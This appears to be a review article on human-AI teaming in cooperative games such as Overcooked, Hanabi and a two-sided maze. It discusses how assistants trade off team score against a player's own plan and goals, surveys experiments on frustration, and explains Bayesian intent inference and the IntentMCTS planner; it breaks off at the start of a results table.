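# Human-AI teaming: serving a player's own strategy while pursuing the team's score

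## How a player's plan can conflict with the team's score

Human-AI teaming is the design and study of teams in which a person and an AI system work on the same task at the same time. In a joint task, the members' combined actions determine the result, as with two cooks in one kitchen or five fighters on one side of an online battle. The human member is the player, and the AI agent that acts alongside the player is the assistant. A joint task usually has a team score, a single measure of the team's success, and designers usually build the assistant to raise it. This works well as long as the player is also doing whatever scores best. But players often settle on a lower-scoring plan because they know it, enjoy it, or thought of it first, and the assistant then has to work alongside them.

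Most research on this problem uses cooperative games. A game has an exact score, a program can record every move, and the players can report afterwards what the assistant was like to play with.

### Overcooked as a test kitchen

Overcooked, a commercial video game in which players control chefs who cook and serve dishes against the clock, dominates this research. Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced a simplified version for experiments in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks move around a grid, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to a serving station. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The floor plans make this difficult. In Forced Coordination, one of the five original kitchens, neither cook can finish a soup without the other. In Counter Circuit, a counter fills the middle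 of the room. Either cook can make and serve soup alone by walking around it, but passing onions across it is quicker. Over 700 papers have since used Overcooked to study how agents cope with partners they have never met, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, for instance "with an onion in hand and a half-full pot ahead, drop the onion in". The reward is the number that designers train or program the agent to maximise, and in Overcooked it is normally the team score. In reinforcement learning, a program finds its policy by trial and error, keeping the changes that bring in more reward. It needs a partner to practise with, and the easiest partner to provide is another copy of the same program. This is called self-play, and much of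 its appeal is that it requires no human players.

### Score, plan and goals

An assistant could serve the team score, the player's plan or the player's goals. The player's plan is the way the player has chosen to do the task, even if it is a bad way. The player's goals are what the player wants from the task besides the team score, such as a high personal score or a satisfying role.

In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 30 experienced players of Honor of Kings, a five-against-five battle game, which goals they most wanted to achieve, with up to five votes each. Victory was among the top five goals, but a high personal score (MVP) received more votes. The sample was small and covered only one game, and players may choose differently in play than when voting on a list, but the result is enough to show that the team score does not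 capture everything players want.

The same paper gives a toy example in which the team score doesn't reflect what the player wants. A coin lies in a passage, and an obstacle separates the assistant from the player. Only the assistant can move the obstacle. It can push the obstacle towards the player and collect the coin itself, or pull the obstacle back and let the player collect it. The team gets the coin either way, but a player who wanted to pick it up is better off only in the second case. Training on the team score alone will not steer the assistant towards that case.

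Players with the same plan can also have different goals. Two players may both cook every soup from start to finish, one because they like making a whole dish and the other because they never noticed that they could pass onions over the counter. A suggestion to work differently would help the second player but require the first to give up something they value. A designer can decide how much weight to give a player's goals against the score only after recognizing that the two are separate.

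### One kitchen, two workable plans

Suppose two players share a kitchen like Counter Circuit, in a round long enough for a handful of soups. If each fetches onions, cooks and serves at their own counter, they get in each other's way a little and finish three soups, worth 60 points. If they form an assembly line, with one passing onions across the middle and the other cooking and serving, they finish four soups, worth 80 points. If one works alone while the other waits for a partner at the assembly line, only the first makes any soup, and the team finishes two, worth 40 points.

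| | Player works alone | Player works the line |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant works alone** | 60 | 40 |
| **Assistant works the line** | 40 | 80 |

The team-optimal plan is the combination of player and assistant actions that scores highest, which here is the assembly line. If the player chooses to work alone, an assistant that carries out its half of this plan goes to the line and waits, and the team scores 40. The team would have scored 60, the most it could still get after the player's choice, if the assistant had worked at its own counter.

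The assistant's best action therefore depends on what the player will do, which the assistant seldom knows for certain. Let *p* be the probability that the player will work the line. Going to the line then earns an average of 80*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 40*p*, while working alone earns 40*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 − 20*p*. Going to the line is better only when *p* is above one third. If the assistant has no information and sets *p* at one half, the line earns an average of 60 and working alone earns 50, so heading for the line at the start of a round is a reasonable guess. Suppose the player then carries three onions to their own pot and *p* falls to one tenth. The line now earns an average of 44 and working alone earns 58, so going to the line has become a mistake even though the kitchen and the scoring are the same.

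This example has two separate losses. The drop from 60 to 40 comes from the mismatch, and the assistant can avoid it by adapting to the player. That loss benefits nobody, whatever they care about. The gap between 60 and 80 comes from the player's plan, which here conflicts with the team's score. The assistant cannot close that gap alone. It would have to persuade the player to switch to the line, and whether it should try or just follow the player is a separate decision.

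### Self-play agents meet people

Self-play produces the kind of assistant that waits at the line, because its only training partner was a copy of itself that always arrived. Carroll and colleagues explained that this had caused little worry before because self-play had given strong results in Go and other competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help. In their illustration, a competitive agent that plans for the worst counts on 3 points and gets 7 when the human opponent errs. In the cooperative version, the agent heads for the branch worth 8, assuming its human partner will do the same. The partner picks the other branch and the team gets 1, the lowest possible score.

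To test the idea in their five kitchens, they recorded pairs of people playing together, trained a simple model to imitate those people, and trained an assistant to play alongside the model. They compared this assistant with one agent trained by self-play and another trained by population-based training, in which a pool of agents practise with one another and copies of the best replace the worst. Both of these agents scored very well with agents like themselves and far worse with a simulated human. Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The assistant scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about level with the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. The researchers guessed that real people had worked out the agents' habits and adjusted to them, which the simulated human could not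 do.

Some of the failures they describe are smaller versions of the kitchen example. In one layout, the self-play agent used only the top pot while people used both, so it waited for a soup from the top pot while its partner was filling the bottom one. In another layout, a ring-shaped corridor, the agents moved as if traffic ran only one way and kept colliding with people coming the other way, until the person gave up and moved.

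It is less clear how much of the lost score came from clashing plans. An agent may also fail because it has no sensible response to a situation it never met in training, such as a plate left on an unusual counter. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tried to separate these causes. They trained ten agents by self-play in each kitchen and paired them with one another. In Counter Circuit, an agent averaged 163 points with its own copy and 59 with a stranger. When they repeated the training with rounds that began from a wide variety of situations, still without any unfamiliar partner, the score with strangers rose to 140. They concluded that most of the failure came from unfamiliar situations, and that the original Overcooked is a poor test of coordination. Unfamiliarity does seem to explain most of the gap, but not all of it, since a difference of 71 points remained in the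 ring-shaped kitchen. Their agents also all pursued the same reward, so none of them stood in for a person who prefers a plan that scores less.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built that case in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. Their kitchen accepts onion soup and tomato soup, but the tomatoes are a long walk away, so the best plan for the team is to cook only onions. They paired several assistants with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot. One assistant came from Fictitious Co-Play, a method that trains an agent with a varied pool of self-play partners. Every partner in that pool had learned to cook onions. The assistant added onions to the tomato pots, which made soups that nobody had ordered, and the team averaged 15.6 points. An assistant whose practice partners had included some with odd preferences averaged 277.9 with the same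 script. Teams in which a real person favoured onions scored around 340, which gives a rough comparison. The tomato plan was thus somewhat worse than the onion plan, but it scored very poorly only when the assistant worked against it. A script that never changes its plan is an extreme partner, however. With real people trying for a high score, the Fictitious Co-Play assistant put a wrong ingredient into a partly filled tomato pot only 0.37 times a round on average, against 0.21 for the better assistant.

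The mismatch can also run the other way, when a partner tries to pass ingredients across the counter and the assistant does not join in. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) used a script that passed onions across the middle of Counter Circuit to four assistants, all built with methods meant for unfamiliar partners. The assistants missed at least three quarters of these opportunities, and two of the four teams scored nothing. One of those two used the method of Yu and colleagues, which had scored 107.5 points in their own test in the same kitchen, with a script that left onions on the counters. The two set-ups differ in detail, and the discrepancy is a reason not to read much into any single pairing.

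Most later training methods addressed the weakness of self-play by varying the practice partners, and then the kitchens too. Zhang and colleagues varied both. They tested six methods with 73 people, in kitchens their agent had never trained in, and theirs scored highest. The newest approach has a language model write the policy as program code. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) report results from one kitchen in a harder version of Overcooked. Self-play agents scored 172 points with their own partners and 36 with strangers, while policies written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196. The strangers were other programs, not people. All of these methods still train or select for the team score. They make an assistant better at fitting in with whatever its partner does, which removes the loss from 60 to 40, but they don't take the player's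 goals into account.

### A disagreement without rivals

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "conflict" for failures of cooperation between agents with different, though not necessarily opposed, objectives, such as users of a common resource who exhaust it. When agents share an objective and still fail, they call it miscoordination. In one experiment on miscoordination, they trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

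The mismatch in the kitchen is of this type. The player wants soups served and the assistant is rewarded when the team serves them, but they differ over how to do it. Disputes over who does what are closer to a conflict of goals, because the player cares about something the team score leaves out. Hammond and colleagues give the example of teammates who both want to win the match but also care who scores the winning point, and they think two people rarely share exactly the same objectives. A teammate who hogs the ball wants the glory, whereas an assistant takes the coin because its designers rewarded only the team's total. The designers can change that reward without bargaining with anyone.

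## Whether serving the player's plan reduces frustration

An assistant that supports a player's weaker plan gives up the chance of a higher team score. The usual justification is that players will find the assistant less frustrating. This is difficult to test because such an assistant also tends to be easier to predict and to waste fewer moves, and either of these could make it less frustrating whatever plan it follows.

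A clean experiment would give players two assistants that were equally skilled and equally predictable and differed only in whose plan they followed. The players would then report how frustrated they felt. The closest experiments vary several things at once, and some measure trust or comfort instead of frustration.

### Players can dislike an assistant that scores well

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, two players build five coloured piles of cards, each running from 1 to 5, for a team score of at most 25. Players see their partner's cards but never their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited supply of tokens to give a hint. A hint points out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. Because hints are scarce, players read more into them than their literal information. Pointing out a single red card may mean "play this now",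 and the game goes badly if the partner doesn't understand that.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, paired 29 adults with two assistants. SmartBot follows hand-written rules. Other-Play learned the game by reinforcement learning, with a method meant to stop it from developing the private codes that self-play agents share with their own copies. The researchers expected players to score higher with Other-Play and to like it better. Each person played three games with each assistant, in varying order and without knowing which was which. They rated 12 statements after every game, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", and answered eight questions at the end comparing the two assistants.

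Team scores did not differ significantly between the assistants (p = 0.709), but players favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight final questions. They preferred it, trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better Hanabi player. The remaining question, about mental workload, had no clear winner. Random deals make Hanabi scores noisy, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in skill. Even so, higher scores did not win players over. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. They totalled 57, 68 and 70 points over three games with it, against 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three chose SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed.

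There is less evidence on frustration itself. The researchers gave players the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire that includes a rating of frustration, but omitted the results for lack of space, so the only evidence is the players' comments. One complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away", and saw no point in going on. According to Siu and colleagues, players who reported little mental effort with Other-Play had often given up on working with it. Players can therefore be frustrated even when they report a low workload, so later researchers cannot safely use workload to measure frustration.

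The 19 self-rated experts and the 10 other players gave SmartBot similar ratings, but the experts rated Other-Play much lower than the others did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. The researchers suggest that experts save effort by recognizing familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. If so, the experts disliked Other-Play mainly because it was unpredictable. But a hint is also part of the player's plan, so when the assistant discards a card that the player wanted it to play, it both surprises the player and ruins the plan. Neither assistant was designed to serve a player's plan, and the experiment does not show how much of the dislike came from the surprise and how much from the ruined plan.

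The gap between score and liking does not seem to be due to the small sample. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested 241 people and again found that the final score predicted their preferences less well than other measures of the agent did.

### A fixed plan that the players did not choose

Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, reported ratings of frustration. They asked 20 people to cook and deliver onion soup with a helper agent in a modified version of Overcooked. In one condition, the instructions told players to adapt to the helper and let them choose any action. In the other, the helper carried out a fixed sequence of actions and the players had a fixed plan of their own, with the next move highlighted in red.

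All 20 players finished the task with the fixed plan. When they were free to choose, six adapted to the helper by taking a bowl from a passing station, and only two of those six finished. Another ten fetched a bowl from the dispenser themselves, and all ten finished. The paper's 50% success rate for this condition includes only these ten, who finished without adapting. If the two who adapted and finished are included, at least 12 of the 20 players succeeded.

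Players then rated four sources of frustration in each condition, from 1 (least) to 5 (most). The averages were:

| Source of frustration | Free choice | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding the next action | 2.75 | 2.2 |
| Understanding the helper's intention | 2.95 | 2.6 |
| Adapting to the helper | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Relying on the helper | 3.0 | 2.6 |

All four differences are in the same direction, but they are small, and the researchers did not test them for statistical significance. Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations of about 1.3 to 1.6. Players also compared the two conditions directly on a scale from 1 (most frustration with free choice) to 7 (most with the fixed plan), where 4 meant no difference. The average was 3.35. With 20 answers and a standard deviation of 1.73, that is about 1.7 standard errors from the midpoint, short of the 2.1 that a conventional test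 requires. There is stronger evidence for a difference in time. Players spent 82 seconds on the task with free choice and 52 seconds with the fixed plan (p = 0.03), but practice could explain part of this difference, since the paper does not mention varying the order of the conditions.

It matters a great deal who chose the fixed plan. Bhambri and colleagues sometimes describe it as the player's own and mention the time players spent selecting it. But the on-screen instructions read "You are given a plan that you can follow" and required players to keep to it. The most natural reading is that the researchers supplied the plan and the players carried it out. Frustration fell most in deciding the next action, the job that the red highlighting took over.

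The experiment therefore suggests that people find a joint task less frustrating when somebody else has made the decisions and the helper behaves predictably. This is quite different from an assistant supporting a plan the player chose, and could be an argument for an assistant that tells the player what to do. The ten players who fetched their own bowls are more relevant. They were asked to adapt but kept to a way of working that did not depend on the helper, and it worked. The paper does not report their frustration separately from that of the players who adapted.

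### Personal goals and preferred tasks

An assistant can also help or hinder a player through the resources they share. In *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence on Human-AI Teams*, Flathmann and colleagues varied how much control an AI teammate had over these resources and combined measurements with participants' own accounts. People's performance could stop improving when the AI took more control over time, while giving up control could encourage them to do better. Working with an AI that had a lot of control also felt more mentally demanding.

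None of this consistently affected whether people accepted the AI teammate. They said their acceptance depended on whether the teammate used its control to benefit their personal goals. This supports the idea that people care about what an assistant does for them as well as for the team. But a player may accept an assistant that gives them what they want and still be frustrated because it is tiring to keep up with. The finding also concerns players' goals rather than their plans, and an assistant could serve a player's goals in a way the player had not planned.

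Gombolay, Bair and colleagues tested something similar in a laboratory imitation of factory work (*Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, 2017). A participant, a robot and an experimenter had to fetch and build eight Lego kits. The robot could fetch but not build, and it ran the scheduling program that assigned everyone's tasks. The 18 participants first said whether they preferred fetching or building, and 14 chose building. Each then worked through three schedules of about equal length. One gave them at most one task of the kind they had not chosen, one ignored their preference, and one gave them at most one task of the kind they had chosen.

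At the end, participants said they would rather work again with a robot that followed their preferences than with one that did not know them, and they liked a robot that went against their preferences least (p < 0.001 for each comparison). These answers are weaker evidence than the p-values suggest, because the questions described what each robot did, and few people would say they prefer a robot that ignores their wishes. In the ratings after each round, which participants gave before being told how the schedules differed, the reported effect of preferences was narrower. Participants felt that the robot liked them less when it went against their preference than when it ignored that preference.

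Surprisingly, people who had more work to do tended to rate the robot and the team more highly. The correlation was positive for 16 of the 21 statements, although only four of these were significant individually. Participants had the most work when the schedule went against their preferences, averaging 448 seconds, compared with 373 seconds when it followed them. The experimenter built faster than most participants, so it was more efficient for the experimenter to build and the participant to fetch, and participants who got the building they had asked for did less work.

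Gombolay and colleagues then separated the two influences with another 18 people. Four schedules combined preferred or non-preferred tasks with a normal workload or about half of it. Both preferred tasks and the normal workload improved the ratings. According to the p-values in the results table, workload significantly affected the ratings of 12 statements and preferences affected 10, though the paper's text reverses these counts. When participants had both preferred tasks and the normal workload, they were also more likely to think that the team had worked as fast as possible, even though every schedule took about the same time.

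The researchers concluded that giving people more of the tasks they like may do more harm than good if it leaves them idle. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that serving the player's plan reduces frustration. A player's request covers only part of what they want, and an assistant that follows it exactly may take away their feeling of being useful. In a cooking game, an assistant that did every job except the player's favourite could easily have this effect.

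The questionnaire had no statement about frustration. The closest statements were about feeling uncomfortable with the robot and finding the work confusing. Discomfort did not differ significantly between the four schedules, but confusion did, varying with both preferences and workload. The participants were young people recruited at a university, and they had only two kinds of task to choose from. The researchers acknowledge that factory workers who are tired at the end of a shift might welcome some idle time.

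### Three explanations for lower frustration

In the shared kitchen example, the player has decided to work alone. One assistant works at its own counter, and another waits at the assembly line. If the first assistant frustrates the player less, the reason could be that it leaves the player's plan intact, that it is easier to predict because it does the same as the player, or that it appears more competent because the team serves more soup.

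The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is the best available test of whether a more competent assistant is less frustrating. The 73 participants each played one short round with six different assistants, in random order. After every round they rated statements from 1 to 5, including "The agent's behavior was frustrating". The assistant with the highest scores received lower frustration ratings than the others. All six had trained for the team score, so designers can evidently make an assistant less frustrating by building a better teammate, without giving the player priority over the score.

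Players also rated the winning assistant as more adaptive and less often in their way. During training, it had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which it could not do well without anticipating its partner's next move. It also adjusted to its partner's skill. When one pot held two onions and another held one, it usually added its onion to the emptier pot if its partner was a well-trained program, which could be expected to finish the fuller one. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to complete the fuller pot itself so that at least one soup would cook. The assistant therefore scored well partly because it fit in with its partner, and it is unclear from the ratings whether people were less frustrated because the team made more soups or because the assistant got in their way less.

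The same data cover 438 rounds, six from each of 73 people, which is enough to check whether frustration still falls as the score rises when a player considers two assistants equally adaptive. If it does not, the score matters mainly as a sign of how well the player and the assistant worked together.

The Hanabi experiment also limits how much competence can explain, since players strongly preferred one assistant despite no detectable difference in score. Perceived competence is harder to rule out, because players thought SmartBot was the better Hanabi player, and their ratings of how well an assistant had played were not significantly correlated with the score. A partner that throws away a useful card looks incompetent at that moment, even if the game ends well. That impression may affect frustration more than the result does, since players learn the result only at the end.

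Predictability fits the complaints about Other-Play and the lower ratings under the fixed plan in Overcooked. It is unlikely to be enough on its own, because an assistant that always waits at the assembly line is perfectly predictable but never helps a player who wants to work alone.

Predictability is also difficult to separate from the player's plan, because making the plan helps a person understand what the team is doing. In another experiment with the Lego kits, Gombolay and colleagues let some participants choose their own tasks while the robot assigned the rest. For others, the robot assigned everything. All of them had three minutes to study the schedule. After about 200 seconds of work, the experimenter stopped the team and asked what each member was doing. Participants who had chosen their own tasks made an average of 0.67 mistakes in their answers, compared with 2.13 for those who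 had chosen none. Only 20 people took part across three versions of the experiment, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the difference is real, letting the player plan makes the assistant easier to predict. An experiment that held predictability constant would then remove part of the benefit it was trying to measure.

The main comparisons line up against the three explanations as follows:

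| Comparison | Served the player's plan or goals? | Easier to predict? | More competent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot against Other-Play (Siu and colleagues) | Not designed to | Yes, according to players | Similar scores, but players thought so |
| Fixed plan against free choice (Bhambri and colleagues) | No, the plan was supplied | Yes | More players finished |
| Preferred against other tasks (Gombolay and colleagues) | Yes, stated preferences | Less confusing | Schedules of equal length |
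| Best assistant against five others (Zhang and colleagues) | Not designed to, but more adaptive | Not separated | Yes, higher scores |

It is plausible but unproven that putting the player's plan first reduces frustration. Only Bhambri's and Zhang's experiments collected ratings of frustration, and neither compared an assistant that served the player's own plan with one that did not. The larger of the two provides good evidence that some assistants frustrate people less than others. The Lego experiments come closest to testing whether serving the player's plan helps, but they measured satisfaction, trust and similar attitudes, not frustration.

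The kitchen example can't show whether serving the player's plan reduces frustration by itself, because the assistant that supports the plan also earns the team more points. In the coin example of Gao and colleagues, the team scores the same whoever picks up the coin. An experimenter could recruit players who want to pick it up, tell them in advance whether the assistant will take it or leave it to them, and ask about frustration afterwards. The score and the player's knowledge of the assistant's next move would then be the same in both cases. If players were just as content when the assistant took the coin, designers could concentrate on making assistants skilled and predictable, without giving up any of the team's score to support the player's plan.

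## Finding out what the player intends

An assistant can support a player's plan only if it has a good idea of what the plan is. In the shared kitchen, it should go to the assembly line when the player is more than one-third likely to work there, so it needs a way to estimate that probability. The player can state the plan, which takes time and attention. The assistant can infer the plan from the player's moves, which requires no extra effort from the player but takes several moves and can give the wrong answer. Or designers can train the assistant beforehand with partners who want different things, which takes a lot of computing and a good guess about what players will want.

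### Inferring the plan from the player's moves

Intent inference usually starts with a list of possible plans and a probability for each. Whenever the player moves, the assistant updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(plan | move) = P(move | plan) × P(plan) / P(move)

P(plan) is the assistant's belief in a plan before the move, and P(move | plan) is the probability that a player with that plan would make the move. Dividing by P(move), which is the same for every plan, makes the new beliefs add up to one.

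P(move | plan) is the hard part because people do not always make the best move for their plan. Most researchers use the Boltzmann model, which treats the player as noisily rational, so better moves are more likely but no move is impossible. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applies it to kitchens modelled on Overcooked. The probability of a move is proportional to e^(β*Q*), where *Q* is the future reward the move leads to if the player is working on a given task. The designer chooses β. At zero, all moves are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability that the player chooses the best move approaches 1.

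Suppose the assistant in the shared kitchen starts at even odds between the two plans. A player who means to work alone steps towards their own counter with probability 0.8. A player who means to join the assembly line does so with probability 0.3, perhaps to get around an obstacle. After one such step, the belief that the player will work alone is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

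and after two it is

(0.8² × 0.5) / (0.8² × 0.5 + 0.3² × 0.5) = 0.32 / 0.365 ≈ 0.88

After one step, the probability that the player intends the assembly line has fallen to 0.27, below one third, so the assistant should now go to its own counter.

An assistant's starting belief about what its partner intends can matter as much as the moves it sees. The agents of Wang and colleagues give a higher starting probability to tasks that take less time. Pairs of these agents needed 35.3 time steps on average to finish a recipe. Pairs that started with the same beliefs but never updated them needed 37.6, while pairs that updated their beliefs but treated every task as equally likely at first needed 50.4. Knowing which task was quickest therefore helped more than watching the partner did. But both members of each pair were the same type of agent and agreed on which task was quickest. A player who prefers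 a slow plan does not fit the assumption that quicker tasks are more likely. If the assistant in the kitchen gave working alone a starting probability of 0.2, it would need to see three steps towards the player's counter, instead of one, before it stopped waiting at the line.

Some moves don't help the assistant tell which plan the player has chosen. A player needs an onion under either plan, so fetching one leaves the belief at 0.5. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, give the example of pancakes and muffins, which both begin with mixing batter. Their robot looks for "critical decision points", where different goals call for different next actions, and acts to bring the person to one sooner while still making progress on the dish. In the shared kitchen, the assistant could put an onion on the middle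 counter and see whether the player picks it up. The method identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the alternatives in a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek. However, it needs a complete list of possible goals and assumes that the person never switches between them. It also lets the assistant shape the player's opening moves, which is awkward if the aim is to follow the player.

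An assistant can also misjudge the person's goal by treating its own inaction as evidence. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, a 2024 paper on assistants that combine instructions and actions, describes one that has not moved yet and concludes that the person's goal must require no help, so it keeps doing nothing. The remedy is for the assistant to update its estimate of the goal only on what the person does and to treat its own actions as outside interventions.

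### Clumsy and short-sighted players

Now suppose the player wants to work the line but is new to the controls and takes two steps the wrong way. Using Bayes' rule, the assistant updates its belief exactly as if these steps were deliberate. Its belief that the player will work alone rises to 0.88, it leaves for its own counter, and the player arrives at an empty assembly line. The team loses 40 points, compared with 20 for the opposite mistake, in which the assistant waits at the line while the player works alone.

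A designer who expects clumsy players can lower β. With two possible moves, halving β takes the square root of the odds between them. Under the solo plan, odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the player's own counter become 2 to 1, so the probability of a step that way falls from 0.8 to 0.67. Under the assembly-line plan it rises from 0.3 to 0.40. Each step then changes the assistant's belief less:

| Player's steps so far | Belief in solo plan, original β | Belief in solo plan, half of β |
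|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One towards own counter | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Two towards own counter | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Two towards own counter, one back towards the line | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Two towards own counter, two back towards the line | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The assistant should work alone when its belief in the solo plan is above two thirds. With the original β, it leaves the line after the first wrong step and returns only after the player has taken two steps back (the 0.67 in the table is just above the threshold). With β halved, it leaves after the second wrong step and returns after one step back. However, halving β also slows its response to a player who does want to work alone.

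If in doubt, it seems better to set β too low than too high. In the simulations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022), assuming too much rationality made the robot overconfident, and it treated people's mistakes as evidence of their preferences. Assuming too little did less harm. Those simulations covered learning preferences from demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. In a timed game, setting β too low also loses points, because the assistant takes longer to infer what the player intends.

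Designers can fit β to data if they have enough. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) used 1,968 recorded cursor movements, each labelled with the user's true goal, for a task much simpler than cooking. Designers can instead estimate β during play. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) treats β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, and *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) applies the same idea to robots that people steer remotely. When the person's input fits none of the known goals, the estimate of β falls. The robot can then stop and ask, as *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) suggests. A low β may mean that the player is clumsy, in which case the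 assistant should wait for more evidence, or that the player's plan is not among the known goals, in which case waiting won't help.

Lowering β also does little for players whose mistakes follow a pattern. In one example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated person looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward without seeing a better one further off. An assistant using the Boltzmann model would take this as evidence that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. In the paper, assuming the wrong kind of error impaired inference far more than the errors themselves did. Similarly, if an Overcooked player has never noticed that onions can be passed across the counter, the assistant may correctly predict that they will work alone but wrongly conclude that they prefer to.

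### Asking the player

A message can reveal what a player intends before they take the first step. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-3 to estimate how likely a given instruction would be under each possible plan, then used Bayes' rule to combine this with evidence from actions. Inference was faster and less uncertain with instructions than with actions alone. More recent work has the language model do more of the reasoning. In a pilot for *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), an agent began by treating four possible goals as equally likely and revised their probabilities as its human partner acted and talked. Teams needed fewer steps with this agent than with a version that did not infer the partner's goal.

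But messages can be vague. Ghose and colleagues point out that someone who just asks for oatmeal has not said what liquid to cook it in, what to put on top or which step comes first. The robot can ask about each, but every question makes more work for the person.

This extra work is a problem in fast games. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 68 people make burgers against the clock with an agent built on the language model GPT-4o mini. Players moved with the keyboard and sent messages by clicking buttons with the mouse. Teams scored less when both sides could send messages than under the other arrangements. With one version of the agent, teams averaged 164 points with two-way messages and 176 when only the player could send them. Most participants thought messaging added to their burden, and they tended to overlook messages.

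The same experiment also tested a version of the agent that inferred the player's habits. Every 75 time steps, it wrote itself a short description of those habits and adjusted to them. This raised the average score from 115.5 to 136 in ten games with a scripted partner, but made no significant difference with people. Players still felt that this agent understood them better, judging mainly by what it did rather than what it wrote.

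### IntentMCTS and the two-sided maze

A turn-based game gives the player more time to explain. In Gnomes at Night, two players move one token through a maze, but each sees a different set of walls and can move the token only where their own side is open. A route blocked for one player may be open to the other, so they have to take turns.

Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024) first tried typed messages in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*. A language model, GPT-3.5, reduced each message to a label such as "up", "reject" or "inquiry". It chose the right label for 74% of test messages. In an experiment with 150 people, teams took fewer turns with this agent than with a silent one in four of the five rounds. In the other round, a long wall cut off the treasure, and the researchers suspected that requests for one move at a time could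 not convey the route around it. The agent also recorded some walls on the player's side that did not exist, either because players had made mistakes or because the model had misread their messages. A newer language model would probably misread fewer messages, but players would still make mistakes.

In *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had players communicate with routes instead of messages. The player and the assistant, IntentMCTS, take turns moving a token through a 9-by-9 maze, and each can make several moves before handing over control. The player can mark a multi-step intent, which is a sequence of cells they would like the assistant to move the token through, rather than a forecast of their own moves.

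The assistant learns about the player's walls only from the player's moves. If the player moves through a gap, the assistant becomes more confident that the gap is there. A direction the player did not take is weaker evidence of a wall, because the player may simply not have tried it.

Reaching the goal adds 100 points and every step subtracts 1. IntentMCTS adds a bonus whenever the assistant's own move lands on a marked cell. For cell number *i* in a route of *m* cells, the bonus is λ^(*m* − *i*), where λ is between 0 and 1, so the last cell is worth 1 and earlier cells are worth less.

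Suppose the player marks a four-cell detour to a cell that is only two steps away. If λ is 0.9, the four bonuses are 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1, a total of 3.44. Ignoring a small discount on later rewards, the detour loses 4 − 3.44 = 0.56 points, while the direct path loses 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the assistant takes the player's route. If λ is 0.5, the detour loses 2.13 points and the assistant takes the direct path. λ determines how literally the assistant follows the player. Since no bonus exceeds the one-point penalty for a step, the assistant cannot gain points by wandering over marked cells.

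To choose a move, the assistant uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations and keeps track of how well each one turns out:

1. From the current position, it follows the moves that have scored best so far, with some preference for moves it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position with an untried move, it adds that move to the tree. It knows its own walls and uses its estimates for the player's.
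3. It continues with random moves for up to 100 steps and adds up the rewards and bonuses.
4. It uses the total to update the score of every move along the path, allowing for the chance that a wall blocks one of the player's moves.

After 100 repetitions, the assistant makes the move it has tried most often. It needs no training and no data about earlier players.

In the user study, 18 university students each played three games with each of three assistants, in no fixed order. One assistant followed its own shortest path to the goal. Another considered only a single requested step, and only to break ties between equally good moves. The third was IntentMCTS. The win counts below are each assistant's success rate multiplied by the 54 games it played.

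| Assistant | Wins | Success rate | Median steps | Median changes of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 21 | 38.89% | 104.5 | 38.5 |
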